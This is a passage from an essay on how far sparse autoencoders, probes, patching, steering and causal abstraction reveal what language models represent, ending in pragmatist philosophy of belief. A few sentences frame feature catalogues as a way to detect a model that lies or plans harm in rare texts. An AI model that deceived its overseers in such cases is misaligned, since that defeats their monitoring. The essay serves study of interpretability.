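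Together, the strong claim and this assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe a model completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the hope that such a catalogue might let researchers check that a model will never lie. Finding more and more interpretable directions is good evidence for the weak claim but much poorer evidence for the strong one, because it doesn't show how much of the computation takes some other form.

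Smith doubts that a complete list of simple concepts exists, because it would require some fact about which concepts are simple. "Dog" seems simple, but it divides into breeds, and it is unclear whether the list should contain "dog", "greyhound" or both. The network might have its own division into simple concepts, but enlarging the autoencoder's dictionary won't necessarily reveal it, because an autoencoder with enough entries could give every input its own entry. If some intermediate size were right, one might expect the results to change noticeably at that size, but Smith knew of no sign of this, even in artificial examples.

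This objection affects the assumption about meaning more than the claim about directions. A network could compute with a definite set of directions even if most of them matched no human concept, and Smith accepts that this is possible.

His next argument is that researchers assign meanings by looking at inputs, but a computation may need variables that correspond to nothing in its input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. The count has an exact function, though it matches no property of the input or output. If a network had a direction for a count like this, the texts that activate it might seem to have nothing in common, and researchers would probably call the direction uninterpretable.

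Smith admits that language models may not contain such counters, but he has encountered a milder case in some small models. A grammatical computation used certain entries as signals of whether a noun was singular or plural, though many of these entries seemed to mean something more specific, judging by the texts that activated them most strongly. He concludes that the meaning of a direction is its use in the network, and that it may differ from one computation to another.

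He gives the most weight to a regress argument. Suppose a model understands the concept of a dog by activating its dog direction. The direction is only a pattern of numbers, so we can ask what makes it an understanding of dogs. If the answer is another representation, the same question arises about that one. If the answer is how the rest of the network produces and responds to the pattern, the understanding lies in that activity and not in the direction alone. The chain has to end somewhere, so part of what a network knows must lie in processing that no further direction represents. For the same reason, saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic direction" explains little. The direction might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, which would be very different abilities.

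In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that the regress had probably always been fatal to any version of the strong claim that includes the assumption about meaning. He is right that a catalogue of features can't explain a model by itself. But the regress doesn't rule out that directions are the vehicles of representation. A defender can accept that a direction is about dogs only because of what causes it and what it causes, and still hold that the network's computation passes through such directions. The defender does have to accept that the directions are not a complete description, because a full one would also need the weights that connect them. On the habit account, those weights explain much of what the network does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, on whom Smith draws, called knowledge tacit when it shows only in how a system is disposed to behave.

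### Dictionaries that disagree

Even if directions carry a network's representations, the directions that autoencoders find might not be the ones the network uses. If they are, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose tested this with pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained both on one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion words and word fragments in the same order. Each autoencoder could learn up to 32,768 directions.

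An algorithm then paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). By this standard, 42% of entries were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries trained on the small model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

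Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable, though on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted new examples well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. So each run missed interpretable entries that another run found.

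The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on activity were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of the penalized type had found more than 90% of entries shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many separate low points, so the starting weights determine which one training reaches. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as the list of features the model really uses.

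Leask and colleagues instead varied the size of the dictionary to find out whether its entries are canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they added single entries from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 trained on the same layer of GPT-2. An entry that improved the reconstruction added information the small dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there. They found entries of both kinds. The small dictionary was therefore incomplete, with no close counterpart for 657 of the larger dictionary's entries, including one for the phrase "make sure".

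Leask and colleagues tested whether entries can be divided by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original entry from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

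This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds, but the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's directions. The "Einstein" direction apparently contains something that its parts don't. A network may also use as a single unit something that we can divide, much as people say "blackboard" without thinking about the colour black.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

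Interpretable entries may not require a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on these randomized networks and scored descriptions of 100 entries from each. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained networks. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that replaced each word with new random numbers every time it occurred.

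One explanation is that the pattern comes from the text. Suppose the numbers entering the network for a word are already a sparse sum, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions for a few properties of the word. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few properties are present in the same amounts, so an autoencoder can find them again. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can even make the activations look sparser.

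The one clear difference was in the later layers, where entries in trained networks depended much less on particular words. In the random networks, entries at every depth mostly responded to one or a few particular words or fragments. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find something that training put there, but argue that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that they do.

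Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations, for which the right answer was known. They built the activations from 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 entries each. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would usually be considered a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, the TopK kind, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly recovered the common directions and missed the rare ones.

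One experiment on real activations from Gemma-2-2B compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. Some had the dictionary's directions frozen at their random starting values, some had the encoder frozen at its random starting values, and some had to keep each direction at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The handicapped autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for locating known concepts in single entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

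The version with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can still have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that leaves room for a lot of learning. Even so, the usual scores can't establish that a dictionary contains the network's own units.

### Properties that don't fit on one line

Some properties seem to need more than one direction, as Engels and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They found that a group of entries in a GPT-2 dictionary together arrange the days of the week in a circle, a result Leask and colleagues cite. Karkada and colleagues found a similar arrangement for the months.

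On an idealised circle, day number k is at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

about 51 degrees from each of its neighbours. A direction pointing at Tuesday then gives a reading of 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and a negative number for every other day. A dictionary could cover the circle with seven entries, one for each day, and all seven would have sensible labels. But if the network works out "three days later" by turning the circle through 154 degrees, the list of labels leaves out the most important thing about the representation. What matters for that calculation is how the entries lie relative to one another. This is a structural correspondence of the kind the picture account describes, and a catalogue that treats each direction separately would miss it.

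A plane also has no natural axes. Any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well, so different training runs may produce different ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses this fact to explain why dictionaries differ between runs. In one experiment, it used artificial data with 100 known directions, of which 20 lay in a single plane and the other 80 did not share a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a given direction among the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. What separate runs learned about the plane still overlapped more than expected by chance.

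If the unstable entries in language models are of this sort, two dictionaries can contain different entries that cover the same region of activation space. That would support the view that the network contains something definite to find. It would not support the strong claim, which requires stable single directions, because only a plane or some larger region would be stable.

### The case for atoms

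*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that some of the disagreement comes from poor training. It compares dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activation patterns. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of entries closely matched the reference after 5 million patterns, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality had almost levelled off by then, so researchers who watch only that measure may stop training long before the entries have settled.

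More data can't remove every disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data end up with the same entries, but they have to assume that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that only one set of directions achieves it. Critics such as Leask and colleagues doubt that there is such a set.

Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect a unique dictionary of features. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with M directions in total and at most K present in any input. They also require that different combinations of K directions never produce the same activations, and that the inputs include every combination of K properties at many different strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary with M or fewer entries can describe the activations exactly using at most K entries per input. An exact dictionary with fewer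 than M entries must use at least 2K of them for some input.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the argument informally with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day. This person might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree by itself, they would need "sidewalktree" and a second word that removes the sidewalk. They would have as many words to learn as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and would need two words to describe the tree instead of one. Separate words are therefore better for describing varied situations briefly. Peng and colleagues call the corresponding directions atoms, and they suggest that the same need for short descriptions explains why nearly all human languages have words for things like rivers, knees and the colour red. This is also an answer to Smith's doubts about a natural list of concepts, since that need would determine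 which concepts are on the list.

The proof assumes that the inputs include every combination of properties. In the example with colours and shapes they don't, because no object is both red and blue. The theorem then doesn't apply, and nine entries for coloured shapes can describe every object more briefly than six separate entries for colours and shapes. Many real concepts also exclude each other, or only occur together. Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result for concepts that form a hierarchy, such as music and jazz. In that case the directions aren't unique, but an autoencoder can still detect when each concept is present.

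They also explain what a dictionary that is too small should contain. If pᵢ is the share of inputs with property i, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all properties beyond the m most common, then a well-trained dictionary of m entries recovers property i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. Growing dictionaries should therefore keep the common properties and add rarer ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should agree on whatever is common in both.

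Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers, mostly for search. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. Around 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close counterpart in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The typical figure was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.

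They also found that a broad entry can disappear as dictionaries get larger and then come back. A small dictionary had an entry for words beginning with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, narrower entries for "ab", "ap" and similar beginnings replaced it for many of those words, but in the largest ones the broad entry recovered. When the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries per input as the largest, the broad entry never disappeared. So some of the splitting that made entries look arbitrary may come from too tight a limit on how many entries can be active per input.

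These figures conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to. Peng and colleagues searched large dictionaries for the entries of a small one, which are mostly common properties. Paulo and Belrose compared two equally large dictionaries, which contain many rare properties, and also required the encoder weights to match. Both results fit the view that common entries are fairly stable and rare ones aren't. But a safety researcher who wants a complete catalogue would probably care most about the rare properties, because a model may lie or plan something harmful in only a tiny share of its texts.

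Stability also doesn't show where the directions come from. If random weights preserve the sparse structure of text, as Heap and colleagues suggest, dictionaries for an untrained network might be stable too. Researchers could check this by repeating Peng and colleagues' tests on networks with random weights. If about 70% of directions persisted there too, they would come from language rather than from anything the network had learned.

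By 2026 fewer researchers were defending the strong claim. Smith wrote in his review that it had become much less widespread, but that people still value autoencoders for exploring and debugging models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a wider move from searching for a model's true parts to judging interpretability methods by measurable results. They argue that these results still need a theory of when they will carry over to new cases. In their view, an autoencoder by itself shows only that a sparse description of the activations exists, and a good label shows only that somebody can predict when an entry will be active. Showing that the network does anything with the direction would take an intervention.

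## Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers first faced the question of whether a network uses the information it contains when they worked with probes, and later when they worked with dictionaries. A probe is itself a small trained program, so if one learns to tell nouns from verbs, the network may have sorted words by grammar, or the probe may have learned the grammar from its own training examples.

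### Probes that learn the answer themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked out a way to tell these apart. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They then made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

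selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with 1,000 units between input and output, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn random tags almost as well. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the flexible probe scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

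The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that, in terms of information, a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds structure are doing the same thing. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar and, under a mild assumption, doesn't lose any, so a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. This makes "the information is present" a very weak claim. Processing does change how easy the information is to extract,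 and for whom. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for people with the key. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tried to measure ease of extraction by scoring probes on how short a description of the tags they allow, instead of on accuracy alone.

Random tags are not a perfect control either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although other tests suggested that this probe contributed the least of its own. The problem may be that activations that identify a word also carry, in a sense, every fact about it, including any tag randomly assigned to it.

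Researchers still use control probes and design them to suit the case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control.

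According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity shows that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the network may not use it.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting information and seeing what the model could no longer do. They used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it, took the direction w that the probe reads (scaled to length 1), and removed that component from the activations:

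h ← h − (w · h)w.

After this step, the probe's output is zero for every word. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so they trained a new one, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows how often BERT's last step still predicted the right word when that word was visible in the input. Before any removal, it did so about 94% of the time.

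| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

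BERT clearly uses part of speech, because removing that information lowered its performance by about 28 points more than removing the same number of random directions. The start of a phrase is the clearest early example of information that is present but apparently unused. A probe could identify it 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT did no worse without it.

The first row is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations, but their test removed 738 directions from a layer with only 768 activations per word. Removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and the difference from the control is only about 5 points. When they repeated the test with the words hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the property did exactly as much damage as removing random directions.

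Hiding the words also changed the result for phrases. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So a network can leave a property unused in one task and use it slightly in another, even at the same layer. The method could also miss some uses of a property, because it removes only what a linear probe can find and acts on the last layer. Earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

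### What a state must do to count

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models in 2023. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must at least be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the criterion about misrepresentation and offers four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents z if

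- R carries information about z,
- the system can exploit this information,
- exploiting it enables behaviour related to z that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman measures information with the formula

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.

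Imagine a network that predicts tomorrow's rainfall from today's weather reports. One of its units is 1 for reports from coastal stations and 0 for all others, and half of the stations are coastal. Reading the unit reduces the uncertainty about whether a station is coastal from 1 bit to 0, so the unit carries all the information there is on that question, and a probe would be right every time. But suppose every weight leading out of the unit is zero. Switching it from 1 to 0 then changes no forecast, so the unit meets Harding's criterion of information but fails the criterion of use.

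The unit also fails Yetman's other three conditions, but that doesn't prove it isn't a representation. Yetman claims only that the four conditions together are sufficient for representation, and stays neutral on whether each is necessary. Even Harding's stricter view rules out only this unit, since the network may keep track of the coast somewhere else.

Now suppose the unit does have an enormous outgoing weight, and switching the unit off for a coastal station makes the network forecast 900 millimetres of rain. The network's behaviour now depends on the unit, but this is poor evidence that the unit represents the coast. The philosopher Rosa Cao asks researchers to match a representational role with a mechanism that plays it. On her view, as Yetman quotes it, changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". If the unit represents the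 coast, switching it off should therefore produce roughly the forecast that the network would give for an inland station with the same temperature, pressure and wind. Yetman gives the example of someone soaking up spilled milk with a street map, which works regardless of which streets the map shows.

### Copying and steering

Testing a state against criteria of use takes an intervention, and the two most common kinds are activation patching and steering.

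Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Take the prompts "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second, but at one layer and one word replaces the activations with the saved ones. The later layers finish the computation as usual. Suppose the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is −6 in the normal Louvre run, +5 in the Colosseum run and +3 in the patched run. The patch has then carried over

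(3 − (−6)) / (5 − (−6)) = 9/11,

or 82% of the difference. Repeating this at every layer and word shows where the model holds whatever decides between the cities. It doesn't show what that is, because the patch also brings along everything else about the Colosseum, such as its age and the gladiators.

Steering is more selective. Like the edit to the taxi network, it adds a chosen direction v to the activations,

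h ← h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. The direction might be the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it, or an entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The most famous example is from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues found a dictionary entry in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. They held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

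The result partly passes Cao's test, since the change in behaviour is clearly related to the bridge. But no ordinary text produces a value that high, and merely representing the bridge would not lead a model to describe itself as one. The experiment shows how the later layers respond to a very large value along this direction, and they may respond differently to ordinary values.

Steering is also unreliable. Tan and colleagues reported in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the same direction could work well on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, and that for several behaviours a reasonable change to the prompt could make steering fail. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two Gemma models and found that prompting controlled the models better than any of the steering methods. Directions from sparse autoencoders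 did worse than directions found by much simpler methods. The network may still use these directions, since steering may fail because a fixed push that suits one context is too strong in another.

### Effects through pathways that normally lie idle

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

Suppose part of a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a sentence is about a man and −1 when it is about a woman, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, and would produce "he" if it were clearly positive and "she" if it were clearly negative. But the second number is 0 for every ordinary sentence, so the network determines pronouns in those sentences in some other way. A researcher looking for the network's representation of gender tests the diagonal direction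 u = (1, 1)/√2.

The state for a man is (1, 0), and its component along u is 1/√2. The state for a woman is (−1, 0), with a component of −1/√2. Patching only this component from the woman's run into the man's gives

(1, 0) − √2 · u = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The second number is now −1, a value it never takes without intervention, and the network writes "she". The direction u would pass both a probing test and an intervention test, even though one of its components carries information the network doesn't use and the other can affect the output but is not normally changed by anything in the network.

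Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models, both when the models identified who receives an object and when they recalled facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the test for such illusions also rules out explanations most people would accept, and that the examples depended heavily on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Still, the two-number case is a reason for caution when searching through many directions for one that works. A sensible precaution is to check whether the edited state resembles any state the network produces without editing.

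### Mappings that fit anything

Some researchers try to go beyond showing that one state matters. They write down an algorithm, map its variables onto a network's internal states, and test whether changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. If the effects match throughout, the researchers say that the network implements the algorithm. This relation is called causal abstraction.

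In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as one likes. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which can't do the task of identifying who receives an object, and still got a perfect match with an algorithm that solves it.

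The reason resembles Newman's objection to Russell. If different inputs leave a layer in different states, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variable for that input, and assign the result to the state as its content. To set the variable to a new value, the mapping can select another state that happens to lead to the required output. The network then passes the interventions, but the mapping does all the computation.

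The usual reply is to restrict the mappings, most often to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The restriction rests on a separate assumption about how networks encode information, and without such an assumption there is no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. There is some independent reason to favour simple mappings, because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. If a variable takes a thousand steps to decode, that layer can't be using it directly. But a layer can do more than take a weighted sum, and some variables, such as the days of the week, seem to lie on a circle, so requiring a single straight direction would sometimes be too strict. A better limit would be to allow only mappings that the part of the network using the information could compute itself.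 The same limit distinguishes the owner of the key, who can decrypt the file, from everyone else who has a copy.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This is stricter than matching outputs, because it excludes an algorithm that gets the right answers by a different method. The requirement alone doesn't solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues raise, since somebody still has to decide what counts as a match between a step and a list of activations.

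### States that many processes read

Besides asking whether any part of a network reads a state, we can ask how many parts do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines this question in Claude models. It draws on a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

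Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Let h be the activations at some layer and word position t, and h′ the final activations at the same or a later position t′. They compute

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

over many positions and 1,000 texts. This matrix describes how a small change at that layer tends to alter what the model is about to say, now or later. Combining it with the model's last step, which turns activations into word scores, gives the directions. Adding a little of the "France" direction makes the model slightly more likely, on average, to say "France" at some point. Only around 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

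The intervention swaps two readings and leaves the rest of the activations alone. If the readings are 3.0 for "France" and 0.2 for "China", they become 0.2 and 3.0. The swap doesn't require readings anywhere near ten times the normal maximum. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word occurs in the prompt. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

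One of their experiments separates presence from use more clearly than BERT's phrase boundaries did. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and set tasks that depend on the language of the passage. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched language halfway. When they replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of it. A probe would have given the same result for all four tasks, although only two of them relied on the representation it read.

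Another experiment shows that much of a probe's direction can have little effect on a model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues used the standard method of averaging activations to build a direction for the unspoken step in two-step questions, then split it into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens readings.

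One experiment used facts about France to test how broadly a model uses a representation. The same swap from "France" to "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The researchers made the swap at every word and across a band of layers, so it could have changed several separate copies at once if they all used the same direction. The result therefore doesn't establish that all the questions draw on one shared state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, draws that conclusion on the grounds that, with separate copies, a single edit could have altered only one answer.

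The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The failures were concentrated among concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, as one would expect if the questions share a state that the lens detects only some of the time.

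The weights provide separate evidence of breadth. In the middle layers, the next layer's units amplify lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, seems to specialise in passing these directions along. When the researchers switched off these heads, which make up 1% of the total, the model's success at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. But its next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

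Some of this breadth comes from the method, because the lens averages over many contexts and so selects directions with widespread effects on the model's output. The amplification and the attention heads are harder to explain that way. However, Anthropic was studying its own models, and outside checks are still small. *J-Space*, an independent write-up, reproduces one modest example on an open model.

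There is a good argument that breadth of use distinguishes a representation from a single-purpose response. If editing a state changed only the capital the network gives, "tends to produce the word Beijing" would describe that state just as well as "represents China". If the same edit also changes the language and the continent, the effects have China in common, and describing them one by one misses this. Yetman objects on similar grounds to Harding's criteria, which tie a representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city.

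But strictly requiring breadth would exclude too much. In another test, the model continued passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so something in it must track their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model had to state the length, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer. Whatever tracks the length during ordinary writing may only determine when a new line starts. It would still carry the right information, reliably guide behaviour and play a causal part in it, which is all Yetman requires.

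The "China" state counts as being about China because each consumer responds to it in its own way and all the responses fit that country. Broad effects alone wouldn't be enough, since a state that made every later layer respond more strongly would have them without being about anything in particular. States can have this pattern of varied but matching responses to different degrees. A state that serves two tasks would have a little of it, and a state that only breaks lines would have none.

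## Representations as habits: the pragmatist account

If an internal state is about China because of how the rest of the network responds to it, those responses explain most of its meaning, and we can ask what the state itself contributes. Pragmatist philosophers started from the responses and treated a person's belief as a readiness to act in certain ways.

### Beliefs as rules for action

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce describes reaching into his purse to pay a horse-drawn tram fare and deciding whether to use a five-cent nickel or five coppers. He calls his hesitation a doubt and his decision a belief, though he admits that both words are far too grand for the occasion. The thinking leaves behind a rule for action, which he calls a habit. For Peirce, two beliefs differ only if they would lead to different actions. People who would act alike in every situation therefore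 hold the same belief, even if they word it differently, just as a tune played in another key is still the same tune.

Peirce writes that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any possible circumstances, however improbable. Shortly afterwards he seems to forget this when he imagines a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and burns up before anything touches it. He says that calling this diamond soft would not be false, only a different way of speaking. But if an untested diamond isn't definitely hard, it's unclear why an untested habit should definitely lead to one action and not another. Legg sides with the earlier passage, since she describes pragmatism as a kind of realism about possibilities. This position is fairly easy to hold about neural networks, because although nobody will ever run a language model on more than a tiny share of the possible inputs,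 its weights determine its output probabilities for all the rest.

Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), attacked the idea that behaviour is a chain of separate events: a sensation, then an idea, then a movement. Psychologists of his time illustrated the chain with a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. Dewey replied that the child begins by looking, which already involves moving the head and eyes. During the reach, seeing guides the hand, and the reaching keeps the eyes on the flame. Because of the burn, the child then sees the flame as something that hurts to touch. "Stimulus" and "response" are therefore names for roles within one continuing activity, and the same event can play both. A sudden noise is a different experience for someone reading than for someone keeping watch alone at night, because they were doing different things when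 they heard it.

A single run of a neural network closely resembles the arc that Dewey criticised, with an input at one end, activations in the middle and an output at the other. His point about roles still applies, because the activations that leave one layer are both that layer's response and the next layer's stimulus, and nothing about the numbers themselves makes them a representation rather than just a step in an action. The loop is mostly missing, however, since each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, but the streets don't change when the taxi network names a move. Networks that learn by acting come closer to what Dewey had in mind.

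Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who had studied Peirce's papers, applied the idea to a chicken. In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he considers a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. He suggests that an action A counts as a belief that p if

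A is useful if and only if p.

Suppose eating a harmless caterpillar is worth 1 to a chicken, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and leaving a caterpillar alone is worth 0. Avoiding a caterpillar is then the better choice exactly when it is poisonous. So avoiding it amounts to believing that it is poisonous, even without an inner picture of poison, and that belief is true exactly when avoidance is the better choice.

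Ramsey didn't offer this as a theory of all belief. In the next paragraph he set the chicken aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), by 1929 he was describing a belief as a map by which we steer. He added that the map had to be finite, since nobody could take in or steer by an infinite one. He kept maps for beliefs about particular matters and treated general beliefs as habits, which he expressed as rules of the form "If I meet a φ, I shall regard it as a ψ".

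He also proposed a standard for judging habits. A habit deserves praise if the degree of belief it produces is close to the proportion of cases in which it leads to the truth. The usual training procedure for networks rewards nearly the same thing. Suppose a share q of the caterpillars with a certain marking are poisonous, and a network gives "poisonous" the probability p whenever it meets that marking. Its average error is

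E = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

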